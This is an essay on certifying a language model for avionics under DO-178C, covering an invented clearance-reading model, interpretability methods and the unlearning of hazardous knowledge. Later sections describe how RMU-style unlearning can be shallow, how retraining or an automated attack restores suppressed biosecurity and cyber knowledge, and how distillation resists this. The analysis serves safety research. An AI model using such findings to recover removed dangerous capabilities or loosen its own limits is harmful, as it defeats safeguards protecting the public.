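Ariane 5 is a harder test because nothing in flight needed the alignment function's results, so an assessor who looked only at its outputs could have called it harmless. The function destroyed the rocket by shutting down the processor it shared with functions the rocket did need. Limits therefore have to cover every way a component can affect the rest of the system, including through shared memory, processing time and error handling.

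Limits also give little protection against wrong answers that look like right ones. The runway system has to be able to turn the aircraft by a few degrees. At 60 metres per second, an aircraft pointing 3 degrees off the runway's direction moves sideways at about 3 metres per second. Starting from the centre of a 45-metre-wide runway, it would cross the edge in about seven seconds. A limit strict enough to prevent this could also block a needed correction. Engineers would have to compare the network's answer with an independent measurement, for example from satellite navigation.

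To make an innocuity argument for a model with unlisted behaviours, engineers would therefore have to show that they had found every path by which the model can affect anything else. They would also have to show that the system can tolerate whatever gets through, including the worst sequence of outputs, or that a check independent of the model stops anything the system cannot tolerate. Finally, they would need to prevent people from accidentally loosening the limits on the model, and prevent the model from loosening them itself.

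The assessment would also need a broader definition of harm. Aviation safety assessments count effects on the aircraft and the people in it, so a model that revealed passengers' passport numbers could pass. Daw and Holloway say other industries can easily adapt the definition, but somebody would have to decide which harms to include before assessing a model with such varied abilities.

For the six defect codes, engineers could plausibly produce all this evidence. If the model instead wrote a paragraph of advice for the mechanic, a filter that checked length and format could miss a false instruction, and the harm would depend on whether the mechanic believed it. If the model could also order parts or change maintenance records, its mistakes could take effect before anyone read them. When a model is allowed to write or do more, the limits alone provide less evidence that it is harmless, so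 assessors have to rely more on testing its behaviour.

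## A language model given one cockpit function

An innocuity argument for the airline's defect sorter does not have to explain what the model's weights are for, as long as the model's answers cannot do unacceptable harm. DO-178C is stricter, and from Level C upwards it also requires developers to account for the software itself. An invented example shows how much of this they could do for a general-purpose language model with one small job in a cockpit.

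Researchers are already testing language models in broader cockpit roles. *LeRAAT* (2025) connects one to the X-Plane flight simulator to advise pilots using live flight data and weather, and *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) evaluates models on emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit. The hypothetical job here is much narrower, so its requirements are easy to write.

### An invented clearance reader

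Air traffic controllers tell pilots by radio which altitude, heading and speed to fly. In the example, a speech recogniser turns the controller's clearance into text, and a language model uses the text to fill three fields, one for each value. A display shows the fields beside the text. The values go to the autopilot only after a pilot has compared the fields with the text and pressed a button.

If the message is "Alpine 214, descend and maintain 6,000, turn left heading 270", the fields should show 6,000 feet, 270 degrees and no speed. The requirements are:

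- C1: If a message to this aircraft assigns an altitude, heading or speed, put the value in the matching field.
- C2: Leave a field empty if the message assigns no value for it.
- C3: Leave all three fields empty if the message is for another aircraft.
- C4: Output only the three fields, with altitudes up to 45,000 feet, headings from 1 to 360 degrees and speeds from 100 to 350 knots.
- C5: Finish within two seconds.

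The company buys a model with 8 billion weights and freezes them. A program of a few thousand lines does the model's arithmetic. Before each message, the model receives a fixed instruction in ordinary English to fill the fields as C1 to C3 require. A short conventional program, the checker, discards any output that is late or breaks C4.

Suppose the safety assessors decide that a wrong value could cause a major failure if the pilot missed it, so the software is Level C. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), this is the most stringent level at which researchers have shown machine learning to be compatible with the usual development process, and they have shown it only for selected applications.

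### Tracing and testing the reader

The checker is ordinary code and traces to C4 and C5. The arithmetic program traces to a description of the model's structure, as the airport-sign detector's did.

The fixed instruction can be traced surprisingly well, because an engineer can link each sentence to C1, C2 or C3 and delete any sentence that has no link. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a preprint on what AI governance could learn from aviation, similarly applies DO-178C's criteria for good requirements to prompts, the text that people give to language models. But the preprint also explains that tracing works for ordinary software because code has a formal syntax and a compiler translates it by fixed rules. The sentence "leave the field empty if the message assigns no value" is closer to a requirement than to code, because no compiler translates it. It affects the output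 only through the model's weights, and nobody can work out beforehand what calculation it will lead to.

For the remaining part, the weights, the engineers can record a link from C1, C2 and C3 to the whole file of 8 billion numbers, but that link is too coarse for a reviewer to use. In the other direction, an engineer who picks one weight cannot find any requirement that explains its value.

Testing goes better. The testers write messages from the requirements, including some with numbers that belong in none of the fields.

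| Message | Requirement | Expected fields |
|---|---|---|
| Alpine 214, descend and maintain 6,000 | C1, C2 | Altitude 6,000 |
| Alpine 214, turn left heading 270, reduce speed to 210 | C1, C2 | Heading 270, speed 210 |
| Alpine 214, altimeter 2994 | C2 | All empty |
| Alpine 214, traffic 1 o'clock, 3 miles | C2 | All empty |
| Alpine 241, climb and maintain 9,000 | C3 | All empty |

The third message is based on a sample exchange in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), in which a controller gives "altimeter 2994" to a pilot flying at 2,500 feet. The number is an air pressure, 29.94 inches of mercury, but it would also be a plausible altitude in feet.

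If the reader passes these tests and thousands more, the testers then measure structural coverage. Processing a single message executes nearly all the arithmetic code, as with the smaller networks, and a few tests of C4 and C5 execute the remaining lines in the checker. Statement coverage is 100 percent, so the testers have no unexecuted lines to explain.

Then an engineer connects a keyboard to the model on the bench, leaves out the fixed instruction and the checker, and asks for a program that sorts a list. The model writes one, and it also explains a chemical reaction and writes a persuasive letter. In Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, Romanski describes a sound implementation as sufficient, necessary and correct. Coverage is supposed to expose unnecessary code, but the clearance reader gets a perfect coverage score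 despite having many abilities it doesn't need.

### Classifying what is left over

*Requirements Traceability Links in the Requirements Chain Part 1* (2022), a guide from Jama Software, which sells tracing tools, gives two possible explanations when a tester finds behaviour without a requirement. Either the behaviour meets a legitimate need that nobody wrote down, or it is orphan code. The cockpit does not need the model's ability to program, do chemistry or write persuasive letters, so the engineers turn to DO-178C's terms for unneeded code.

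These abilities can run in the aircraft, so they are not dead code. If a question about chemistry came over the radio, the model might compute an answer despite the fixed instruction. The checker would discard the answer, but the aircraft's computer would already have run the calculation.

The model's surplus abilities don't count as deactivated code, even though the checker blocks the answers they produce. Deactivated code has to trace to a requirement, and Pothon notes that DO-178C's revised definition makes clear that such code is intentional. The aircraft project never intended the model to write programs, though the model's developer may well have.

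Of the three categories, extraneous code fits the model's surplus abilities best, but Pothon describes it as code or data that results from an error, whether or not it can run. Training the model broadly was not an error, because its developer wanted to sell a broad model. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* classes any element without a requirement above it as extraneous, whether or not it results from an error, and counts it against the applicant even if it works correctly. If an error were strictly necessary, the surplus would belong to none of the three categories. DO-178C would then require developers to delete a forgotten bench switch but have no rule for an unrequested ability to write software. The broader reading is more sensible, and it requires the developers to remove the surplus.

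Other industries define these categories differently. *Coding Guidelines and Undecidability* (2022) compares several standards and finds that they give "dead code" incompatible meanings. ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, lets developers cite "accepted dead code" as a reason for incomplete coverage. A car maker might therefore reach a different conclusion about the same model.

A capability's category also gives little information about its risk. A model that can only fill in three number fields can do almost nothing with its ability to write programs. Its ability to persuade is harmless there too, but that could change if a later version added a fourth field in which the model explains its reading of the message. The pilot's comparison is the main protection against a wrong value, and a fluent explanation could lead the pilot to dismiss a justified doubt. Persuasion would become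 more dangerous but stay in the same category.

### Code and abilities

One could object that DO-178C's definitions are about code, and an ability is not code. Ordinary programs contain routines that can do more than the aircraft needs. A routine that sorts waypoints by distance could also sort fuel prices, and no reviewer would call it extraneous for that reason. By the same reasoning, if the weights are needed to read clearances, they trace to C1, and their use for chemistry is irrelevant.

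This is quite a strong reading of the words. But the sorting routine has a low-level requirement to return any list in ascending order, whether the list contains waypoints or fuel prices, so testers can verify everything the routine does. A comparable requirement for the model, covering both clearances and chemistry, would have to describe correct answers to nearly any text.

Classifying the weights as data leads to the same problem. If the company treats them as a parameter data item, it has to verify all the behaviour that results from them, as Dmitriev and colleagues pointed out for their sign detector. According to Pothon, it also has to show that the file contains no unintended element and that each value is correct. The engineers can check that the file holds 8 billion numbers in the right format, but they have no requirement against which to check the value of any one of them.

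So the objection to the label "extraneous code" is correct, but it saves the company little work, because the company still has to account for what the weights can do.

### Whether the function needs the surplus

A more practical objection is that the reader works because of the model's broad knowledge of other subjects. If so, removing that knowledge would damage the function.

*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* includes a sample exchange that shows why breadth might help. One message warns the pilot of "a banner toe", presumably a mistranscribed "banner tow", an aircraft pulling an advertising banner. A program with a grammar of standard phrases could read "descend and maintain 6,000", but the company would want a language model for garbled messages and for a hurried controller who says "bring it back to 210 and go down to 6". To fill the fields, the model has to work out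 that 210 is a speed and that 6 means 6,000 feet. It learned to do this from an enormous amount of ordinary English, from which it also learned how people argue. Filling fields in an exact format is also a little like writing code.

Chemistry knowledge is harder to justify, because a controller has no reason to ask about reactions and the reader probably never uses it. Chemistry texts might still have helped during training, for example by giving the model practice with numbers and units. Engineers might be able to remove the chemistry after training and keep the skill with numbers, unless the same weights still served both. The nine-weight network had this problem, and setting one weight to zero removed both the error and the required behaviour.

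Researchers have found evidence of both sharing and separation inside language models. Anthropic found that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku handles the same prompt in three languages with similar internal steps, a result Willison highlights in his blog post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) explains that one weight can take part in many such processes and contribute differently to each. Evidence of separation comes from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), in which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues split a small language model into parts and found that it needed only a few of them for any given input. They edited some of those parts by hand and changed how the model predicted emotions.

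Bushnaq and colleagues explicitly assume that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms on every input, since a network that did could not be divided into separable units. Their results make this assumption plausible for a small model, but do not show that a large model's mechanisms for chemistry are separate from those for reading clearances.

The two sides can settle the matter only by testing each capability in "the surplus" separately. The direct test is to remove one capability, repeat the clearance tests and see whether the score falls. The tests would need many garbled and unusual messages, because a model that had lost some general knowledge might still read the standard phrases perfectly.

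### Writing requirements for the surplus

The company might try to keep the model's surplus abilities by writing derived requirements for them and sending these, with reasons, to the safety assessors. For example, the software team could write "D1: The model shall be able to write computer programs" and then disable that ability. Because the ability would trace to a requirement, it would look like deactivated code.

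To do this for everything the model can do, the team would need a list of its abilities. In their Level C study, Dmitriev and colleagues found it "practically infeasible" to directly identify the derived requirements inside their networks, which only had to find signs. For the clearance reader, the team could list the abilities it knew about, but any it discovered later would be untraced.

D1 is also a bad requirement. It doesn't specify which programs, in what language or how good they must be, so two testers could run the same test and disagree about the result. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* lists the qualities requirements should have under DO-178C, including being unambiguous, verifiable and free of unintended functionality. A requirement whose only purpose is to legitimise unintended functionality fails the last of these almost by definition.

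The team then has to give a reason for D1, and the honest reason is that the model came that way. This resembles the "commonality" reason that kept Ariane 4's alignment function running on Ariane 5, and an assessor should ask for a better one. Even if the assessor accepted it, the team could not meet the other conditions for deactivated code without knowing what it was deactivating.

A single general requirement would avoid the list. If D1 read "The model shall respond to any text with suitable text", every weight would trace to it, but reviewers would learn nothing from the complete set of links.

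Derived requirements are more useful when they restrict the model. For example, the team could require the computer to clear the model's memory after each message, so that an earlier transmission cannot affect a later reading. Testers can check this requirement, which the aircraft's designers would never have thought to specify. It limits what the model's surplus functionality can do, much as an innocuity argument would, but does not give that functionality a purpose.

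### Anthropic's circuit tracing

If engineers cannot write requirements for the model's abilities from outside, they could look inside it for parts that match the requirements they already have. Aravantinos and Diehl left this kind of research out of their 2018 proposal because they considered it too immature. But they did not set a very high standard for a trace. In their account, a trace ensures that a requirement justifies a piece of code "without being a structured or formal justification". Researchers would have to isolate a part of the network and describe what it does well enough for an engineer to match it to C1.

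A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers and pass these lists through a series of layers. In each layer, a step called attention moves information between tokens, and then a block of neurons processes each token separately. Neurons are poor units for tracing because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

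*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Anthropic replaced the neurons with "features", units that are easier to interpret. The team trained a second network to reproduce the output of the neuron blocks using these features, only about a hundred of which are active for any one token. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as a particular word or the instruction to produce a certain letter. The team trained sets of up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

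When the researchers replaced the 18-layer model's neurons with features, the substitute's most likely next token matched the original's in only 50 percent of cases. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence, so the figure would probably be higher if easier tokens were included. The figure also measures only whether the outputs match, and two models can produce the same token in different ways.

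To study a single prompt, the team corrects the substitute's remaining errors so that its output exactly matches the original's, then graphs how the active features influence one another. In one example, the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promoting the first letter of that word. The full graphs are too large to read, so the researchers keep only the most influential parts. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20 percent. The graph for a single prompt may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

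The team checked graphs by strengthening or weakening a feature in the original model and seeing whether the rest of the model changed as the graph predicted. The results generally matched the predictions, with some deviations.

For the clearance reader, the most serious omission is attention. The method holds the attention patterns fixed, so a graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it. In "turn left heading 270, reduce speed to 210", the main risk is that the model puts 210 in the heading field. An engineer could see in the graph that "270" reached the heading field but not why the model chose it over "210".

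### Models with most weights set to zero

To make models easier to analyze, OpenAI researchers forced most of a model's weights to zero during training, which left each neuron with few connections (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). They then looked for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still perform a simple task.

These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, "dense" models that predicted text about equally well. The researchers could make a circuit as accurate as they liked by including more connections. When they removed only the circuit, which was a tiny fraction of the network, the model became much worse at the task.

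The circuits are therefore sufficient and necessary for their tasks. Romanski uses both words, along with a third, to describe airborne software, but he applies "necessary" to everything in the program, whereas here it applies to one circuit. If the clearance reader had a circuit for altitudes, removing it would show that the reader needs that circuit, but not that it needs anything else in the network, or what the rest is for.

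*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained one at a time, and a weight of zero needs no explanation. This is the closest anyone has come to reading a network line by line. The same was not true of the dense models tested, including Pythia-70m, a small model that researchers often study.

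A company that wanted this advantage would need to buy or train a sparse model, not an ordinary one. The 2026 researchers describe sparse models as retaining "some" ability to model language, which may not be enough for garbled radio messages. OpenAI's team also trained sparse models together with "bridges" that translate between a sparse model's internal states and those of an existing dense model. A bridge could help engineers study the dense model, but the aircraft would still run the dense model's weights.

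### Splitting the weights into mechanisms

A third group of methods takes an ordinary trained network and divides its weights into parts. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version and noted that a mechanism may extend over several layers, so researchers cannot simply study one layer at a time. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains how a second version reduced the computation needed by using very simple parts and training a helper network to predict which of them matter for each input. Bushnaq and colleagues developed the third version and applied it to a complete but small language model with four layers and 67 million weights.

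The weights of a layer form tables of numbers called matrices. The method writes each matrix as a sum of "subcomponents", each of which detects one pattern in the incoming numbers and adds one pattern to the outgoing ones. A tiny made-up subcomponent shows how weights can be idle:

```
        | 1  2 |
    W = | 2  4 |     W × (1, 0)  = (1, 2)
                     W × (2, −1) = (0, 0)
```

For the input (1, 0), it adds 1 and 2 to the outgoing numbers. For (2, −1), its weighted inputs cancel out and it adds nothing, so an engineer could delete it without changing the result for that input. The program does the same multiplications in both cases, so code coverage is the same for both.

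The researchers train the subcomponents to satisfy four conditions. They must add up to the original weights, with an extra term for any remainder. As few as possible should matter for any one input. Removing the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, should not change the output. Each subcomponent should be as simple as possible.

The third condition is the hardest to check, because there are too many combinations of parts to remove to try them all. Suppose one part adds 5 to a number and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a careless test would class both as unneeded, although removing either alone would change the answer. The second version of the method tried random combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues instead search for the combination that does the most damage, which makes this mistake much less likely.

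People could often recognise what the resulting parts did. Some worked together to close brackets, and others to choose between "his" and "her". Many were spread over several attention heads, the units that carry out attention, so the method can handle at least some of what circuit tracing leaves out.

For avionics, the main benefit of a decomposition is that it could make coverage informative again. The testers could run all the clearance tests and record which subcomponents mattered for at least one of them. The rest would be like the unexecuted lines in the landing-gear routine. The testers could examine each one and decide whether it needed another test, served an unwritten requirement or did not belong in the cockpit. This would not be conclusive, since a subcomponent that matters for clearances may also be used for chemistry, but it would show the testers which parts to investigate,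 which ordinary coverage cannot do.

The computing needed is an obstacle, because the hypothetical clearance reader has more than a hundred times as many weights as the model that was decomposed. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that needs less computing because it recovers only the mechanisms that process a chosen set of data. A company that chose clearance messages would learn how the model reads clearances, but the rest of the weights, which it most needs to examine, would remain undivided.

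### From a mechanism to a requirement

Suppose the analysis became practical and researchers found a subcomponent in the clearance reader that responds to "descend and maintain" and prepares the altitude field. An engineer could link it to C1. Suppose they also found one that gives more weight to the second altitude when a message contains two. This may be sensible, because controllers correct themselves, as in "descend to 6,000, correction, 7,000." It would be wrong for "descend to 6,000, expect 4,000 in ten minutes", where the second altitude is only advance notice.

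The researchers could describe that mechanism perfectly and still not know whether it belonged in the aircraft, because C1 does not mention corrections. Finding a mechanism gives engineers something to trace, as a line of source code does, but they still need a requirement to trace it to. People who know what the aircraft needs would have to decide what the reader should do, write a derived requirement and send it to the safety assessors.

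Descriptions of mechanisms are also less dependable than source code. Researchers usually name a part after looking at the inputs that activate it, and they increasingly use other language models to write the names. A part might be named "altitude instruction" even though it also responds to prices or town populations, because nobody included those among the examples. A programmer can misname a routine too, but a reviewer can discover the mistake by reading the code. Circuit tracing adds another problem, because its features belong to the substitute network, which may work differently from the one in the aircraft.

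### Behaviours that nobody chose to explain

All these methods begin with inputs that researchers choose. A graph from circuit tracing covers one prompt, and a circuit in a sparse model covers one task. An engineer could collect correct explanations of how the model handled ten thousand clearances and still not know whether it can write malicious software, because handling a clearance would not use that ability. Upward tracing under DO-178C starts with all the code in the program.

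A full decomposition comes closer to this, because its parts have to add up to all the weights. Engineers could, in principle, search the parts for any that nobody had explained. They could also measure the remainder, although even a small one might matter. In the nine-weight network, a single weight decided whether a truck in glare counted as a sign.

Engineers with a complete list of a model's parts would still not know everything the model could do. A model may have a part that recognises chemical names, another that puts steps in order and a third that converts units, each with a harmless use. Together they could produce instructions for making a poison. The engineers would also have to know how the parts combine on inputs that nobody has tried. Ordinary programs have this problem too, but their designers limit it by specifying which routines may call which others and what data they may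 pass on. Training imposes no such limits, so engineers would have to discover the possible combinations after the model is trained.

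## Unlearning as the removal of untraceable code

Under DO-178C, developers who find code that traces to no requirement should remove it, analyse the effect of removing it and repeat any affected verification. The closest equivalent for a trained model is unlearning, or changing the weights so that the model no longer has a chosen piece of knowledge or skill. By 2024, researchers could make a model fail an exam on a subject in which it had scored well. Most of the evidence since then suggests that the usual methods suppress the knowledge but leave much of it in the weights.

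### Deleting a line and unlearning a subject

To remove the bench switch from the landing-gear routine, an engineer deletes lines 10 and 11. The engineer then checks whether anything else in the program relied on the switch, reruns the tests, and compares the old file with the new one to confirm that nothing else changed. These steps are easy because the deleted lines implement only the unwanted behaviour.

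Unlearning starts from examples because a model's knowledge of chemistry isn't written in lines of code that engineers can delete. Engineers collect a "forget set" of texts that contain the unwanted knowledge and a "retain set" of texts that the model should still handle well. They then train the model further until it does badly on the forget set while its results on the retain set stay about the same.

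Much of the early work on unlearning concerned privacy. If a person asks a company to delete their records, the company may also have to remove traces of those records from a model it has trained. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) considers this the most viable use of unlearning, because the company can identify the data it has to remove. The paper is much less optimistic about removing whole capabilities, which can draw on knowledge from many parts of the training data.

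### The WMDP benchmark

Researchers who wanted to make models unlearn dangerous subjects needed a public test to measure their success. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, released one with 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, though the conference version of the paper has 3,668. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The questions cost more than $200,000 to develop. Each has four possible answers, so a model that guessed at random would get about 25 percent right.

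The exam is a proxy because publishing real weapons knowledge would help attackers. Its questions cover subjects that lead up to the dangerous knowledge, are closely related to it or form part of it. The team also withheld 122 biosecurity questions as too sensitive to publish and used them for a private check. One model scored about the same on the private and public questions, before and after unlearning, which is decent evidence that the public score is a fair proxy.

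Li and colleagues treat a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge needed for malicious use. A high score is harder to interpret because a model may have the facts without being able to combine them into a plan.

### How Representation Misdirection for Unlearning works

Along with the benchmark, Li and colleagues published an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). Researchers still compare new methods with RMU. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for instance, uses RMU as the only comparison in its tests on larger models.

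RMU works on activations, the lists of numbers that a model's layers compute for each token. When the model reads text from the forget set, RMU trains it to produce a large, meaningless pattern in one chosen layer. When the model reads text from the retain set, RMU trains it to produce the same activations as before. Training does both by reducing a single number, the total loss:

```
forget loss = average over forget-set tokens of || new(t) - c*u ||^2
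retain loss = average over retain-set tokens of || new(t) - old(t) ||^2
total loss  = forget loss + alpha * retain loss
```

Here `new(t)` is the chosen layer's activations for token `t` in the model that engineers are changing, and `old(t)` is the same activations in an untouched copy of the original. The list `u` contains random numbers, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. The engineers draw it once and keep it fixed throughout training. The number `c` sets how large the meaningless pattern is, and `alpha` sets how strongly training protects the retain set. The double bars with the exponent mean that the computer subtracts one list from the other, squares each difference and adds up the squares.

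A made-up layer with two activations shows how the two losses compete. Let `u` be (0.6, 0.8) and `c` be 10, so the meaningless pattern is (6, 8).

| Token from | Activations before | Activations after | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | (1, 2) | (5, 7) | 61 | 2 |
| Retain set | (3, 1) | (3, 1.5) | 0 | 0.25 |

If `alpha` is 100, the change lowers the total loss from 61 to 27, so training favours it even though it slightly alters how the model processes the retained text. If `alpha` is 1,000, the same change would raise the total to 252, and a change that alters this processing less would be needed.

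The method changes some of the model's weights while keeping the activations on retained text fixed as far as possible. Li and colleagues changed only the weights of the chosen layer and the two before it. Their experiments suggested that the later layers have difficulty processing the enlarged activations, so the model can no longer answer properly.

The researchers used biology papers and documents about cyberattacks as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set. They did not train on the exam questions themselves. They had also collected harmless texts on biology and computing, but RMU worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the forget set, because the model could relearn the forgotten material from similar texts. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

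### The results of 2024

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open models that were among the best of their size at the time. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many academic subjects. All figures are percentages of correct answers, and random guessing would score 25 percent on every test.

| Model | Biosecurity, before → after | Cybersecurity, before → after | General knowledge, before → after |
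|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

RMU eliminated between 79 and 89 percent of each model's advantage over guessing and lowered general-knowledge scores by one or two points. The three older methods tested on Zephyr-7B did much worse. The one that most reduced the biosecurity score still left it at 43.8 percent, and it lowered the model's conversation rating from 7.33 to 1.43.

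Although the average loss was small, the model did far worse in virology and computer security, including at an introductory level, while keeping its scores in college biology and college computer science. An engineer analysing the effect of the removal would therefore need results for each subject that the aircraft function depends on.

Reverification would also take more work than for ordinary code. After deleting the bench switch, an engineer can follow the links between routines to find which tests to repeat. In the hypothetical clearance reader, which turns air traffic control messages into three numbers, every message passes through the layers that RMU changed, so the testers would have to repeat all their tests.

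The testers might still miss moderate damage. Suppose the reader made 10 mistakes in 10,000 messages before unlearning and 15 in a fresh 10,000 afterwards. Random variation could easily produce that difference. They would need about 40,000 messages each time for the same 50% rise to be convincing.

### Whether the knowledge is gone

Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge in two ways. They trained simple classifiers to read the correct answers from the model's activations, but the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated attack that searches for text that breaks a model's defences. The attack got the answers from the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, while the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500. But they tested only one question from each field, so the attack is weak evidence about the rest. They also conceded that RMU, by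 altering only three layers, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

Later work supports that concession. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared Zephyr-7B with its unlearned version. According to Barez and colleagues' summary, a significant part of RMU's effect comes from noise that the model adds when it detects a harmful context. They also cite a study suggesting that RMU can fail if activations for harmful text are larger than the noise.

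On this account, RMU partly builds a detector into the model and connects it to a jammer. DO-178C would treat that as disabling a function, and developers may keep disabled code in the aircraft only if it traces to a requirement. The clearance reader's knowledge of virology does not trace to any requirement.

The jammer could also cause a new failure. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports that methods of this kind can make a model less robust or make it produce nonsense. If a controller mentioned a toxic spill in the same message as a new altitude, the detector might react to the spill and interfere with how the altitude is read. The checker would discard nonsense in the wrong format but would pass a wrong altitude of 9,000 feet. Testers would therefore have to add messages that combine valid clearances with words from the forgotten subject.

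### How easily further training restores it

The most revealing tests train the model further after unlearning and measure how quickly the knowledge returns. Barez and colleagues cite several studies in which a few examples were enough to restore it. In some of them, the examples were harmless and unrelated to the unlearned subject.

*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) had models unlearn 10 percent of a dataset, then retrained them on a tenth of the forgotten material, or 1 percent of the whole. Models scored higher the less of an answer they needed to see before they could complete the rest. During retraining, a model that had not previously trained on the forgotten material stayed near its low starting score. The score rose sharply for a model that had unlearned the material through RMU with ordinary weight updates.

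However, updates that take account of the structure of each weight matrix reduced the knowledge that retraining could recover, for every unlearning method tested. The best combination of update and unlearning method stayed close to the model that had never seen the material. The test used answers from one dataset and one amount of retraining, so it does not show that a broad skill such as programming would be equally hard to restore.

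Li and colleagues did not require RMU to withstand retraining. They reasoned that a company with private weights can apply unlearning just before it offers the model to customers. An aircraft's computer would also run frozen weights, so an outsider could not easily retrain the clearance reader.

But the avionics company might restore the knowledge by accident if it bought an unlearned model and trained it further on thousands of clearances to improve its accuracy. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) calls syntax "the hidden driver" of unlearning failures in its subtitle. If sentence structure matters that much, choosing training texts on a harmless subject would not be enough to prevent this. The company would have to retest for the forgotten knowledge after every round of training, much as Knight Capital needed to retest Power Peg after moving its counter.

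### Training a new network on the unlearned model's outputs

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a model that behaves as if it had forgotten something has really lost it. They trained a small, 100-million-weight language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. Korean was the skill they would try to remove. They trained another model of the same design on only the English and called it the oracle, because it showed how a model without Korean should behave.

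The researchers then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs on both languages until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. A test of outputs alone would have suggested that the unlearning had succeeded. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model recovered the language much faster than the oracle learned it. A parallel experiment, which tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, gave the same result.

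A third network started from random weights and learned to copy the same oracle. It behaved like the others before retraining, but during retraining it learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. Both copies had learned from the same outputs, so the difference between them must have come from their starting weights.

In practice, a company that wants to remove a skill has no oracle to copy, so Lee and colleagues copied an ordinary unlearned model instead. They first removed the skill with one of three unlearning methods, including RMU, then trained a network with random starting weights to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs. This kind of training is called distillation, and developers already use it to make cheaper models. The new networks resisted retraining far better than the unlearned models they had copied, and in some cases nearly as well as the oracle.

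The results of distillation still depended on the quality of the unlearned model. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the model with 62 percent accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8 percent on the forgotten operations. A method that makes the model as uncertain as possible about forgotten material left it with 80 percent and 1.3 percent, respectively. Distillation after RMU gave correspondingly weaker results.

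Starting from random weights is expensive, so the team also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights and repairing them by distillation. For each weight, the computer calculates:

```
damaged weight = (1 - alpha) * unlearned weight + alpha * beta * noise
```

This `alpha` is unrelated to the `alpha` in RMU. With an `alpha` of 0.6 and a `beta` of 0.1, an old weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.2 give a new weight of 0.212. If both settings are 1, none of the old weight remains and the network starts from scratch. A higher `alpha` made the removed skill harder to restore but required more training to repair the wanted skills.

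At its strongest setting, this method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 percent of the computing that retraining took. People had to label only 0.01 percent of the training data as wanted or unwanted, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

The results on hazardous knowledge were less favourable. Lee and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, against seven kinds of retraining attack. Distillation consistently slowed the recovery of biosecurity and cybersecurity knowledge, but it lowered the MMLU score by 4.88 percent on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that they trained too little, since they used only 0.015 percent as much text as the model's original training did. They expect developers with larger budgets to do better, which is plausible,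 but they did not test it in the paper.

For the clearance reader, distillation comes closest to deletion because the company would not carry over the old weights. The result would effectively be a new model, which would need its own test results.

### Knowledge that the function may need

Unlearning also requires someone to decide what to remove, and Barez and colleagues argue that this decision is often difficult even if the method works perfectly. Much dangerous knowledge has legitimate uses. Details of a software vulnerability can help an attacker break into a system, but they can also help its owner repair it. A model that has lost those details may also fail to recognise the same weakness in code it writes.

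An airline might want its message summariser to have no knowledge of toxic chemicals, but if the crew needs a summary of a message about leaking cargo, the model has to recognise which of the listed substances is dangerous. Whoever writes the forget set would have to separate knowing that a substance is poisonous from knowing how to make it, and the same texts often contain both.

A model can have some dangerous abilities without having been trained on dangerous text. Barez and colleagues point out that a model could reconstruct a method of attacking software from basic programming concepts. Even if a forget set contains every known document about an attack, the model could therefore still be able to work it out. Removing the basic concepts would prevent this, but it would also damage much of the model's ordinary programming ability.

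Engineers may need several attempts to define the target, because each round of testing can reveal another form of the unwanted ability. Each round of unlearning usually does some damage to the model, and the damage accumulates because the next round starts from the damaged model. Barez and colleagues add that safety techniques can interfere with one another, so two that worked separately may not work together.

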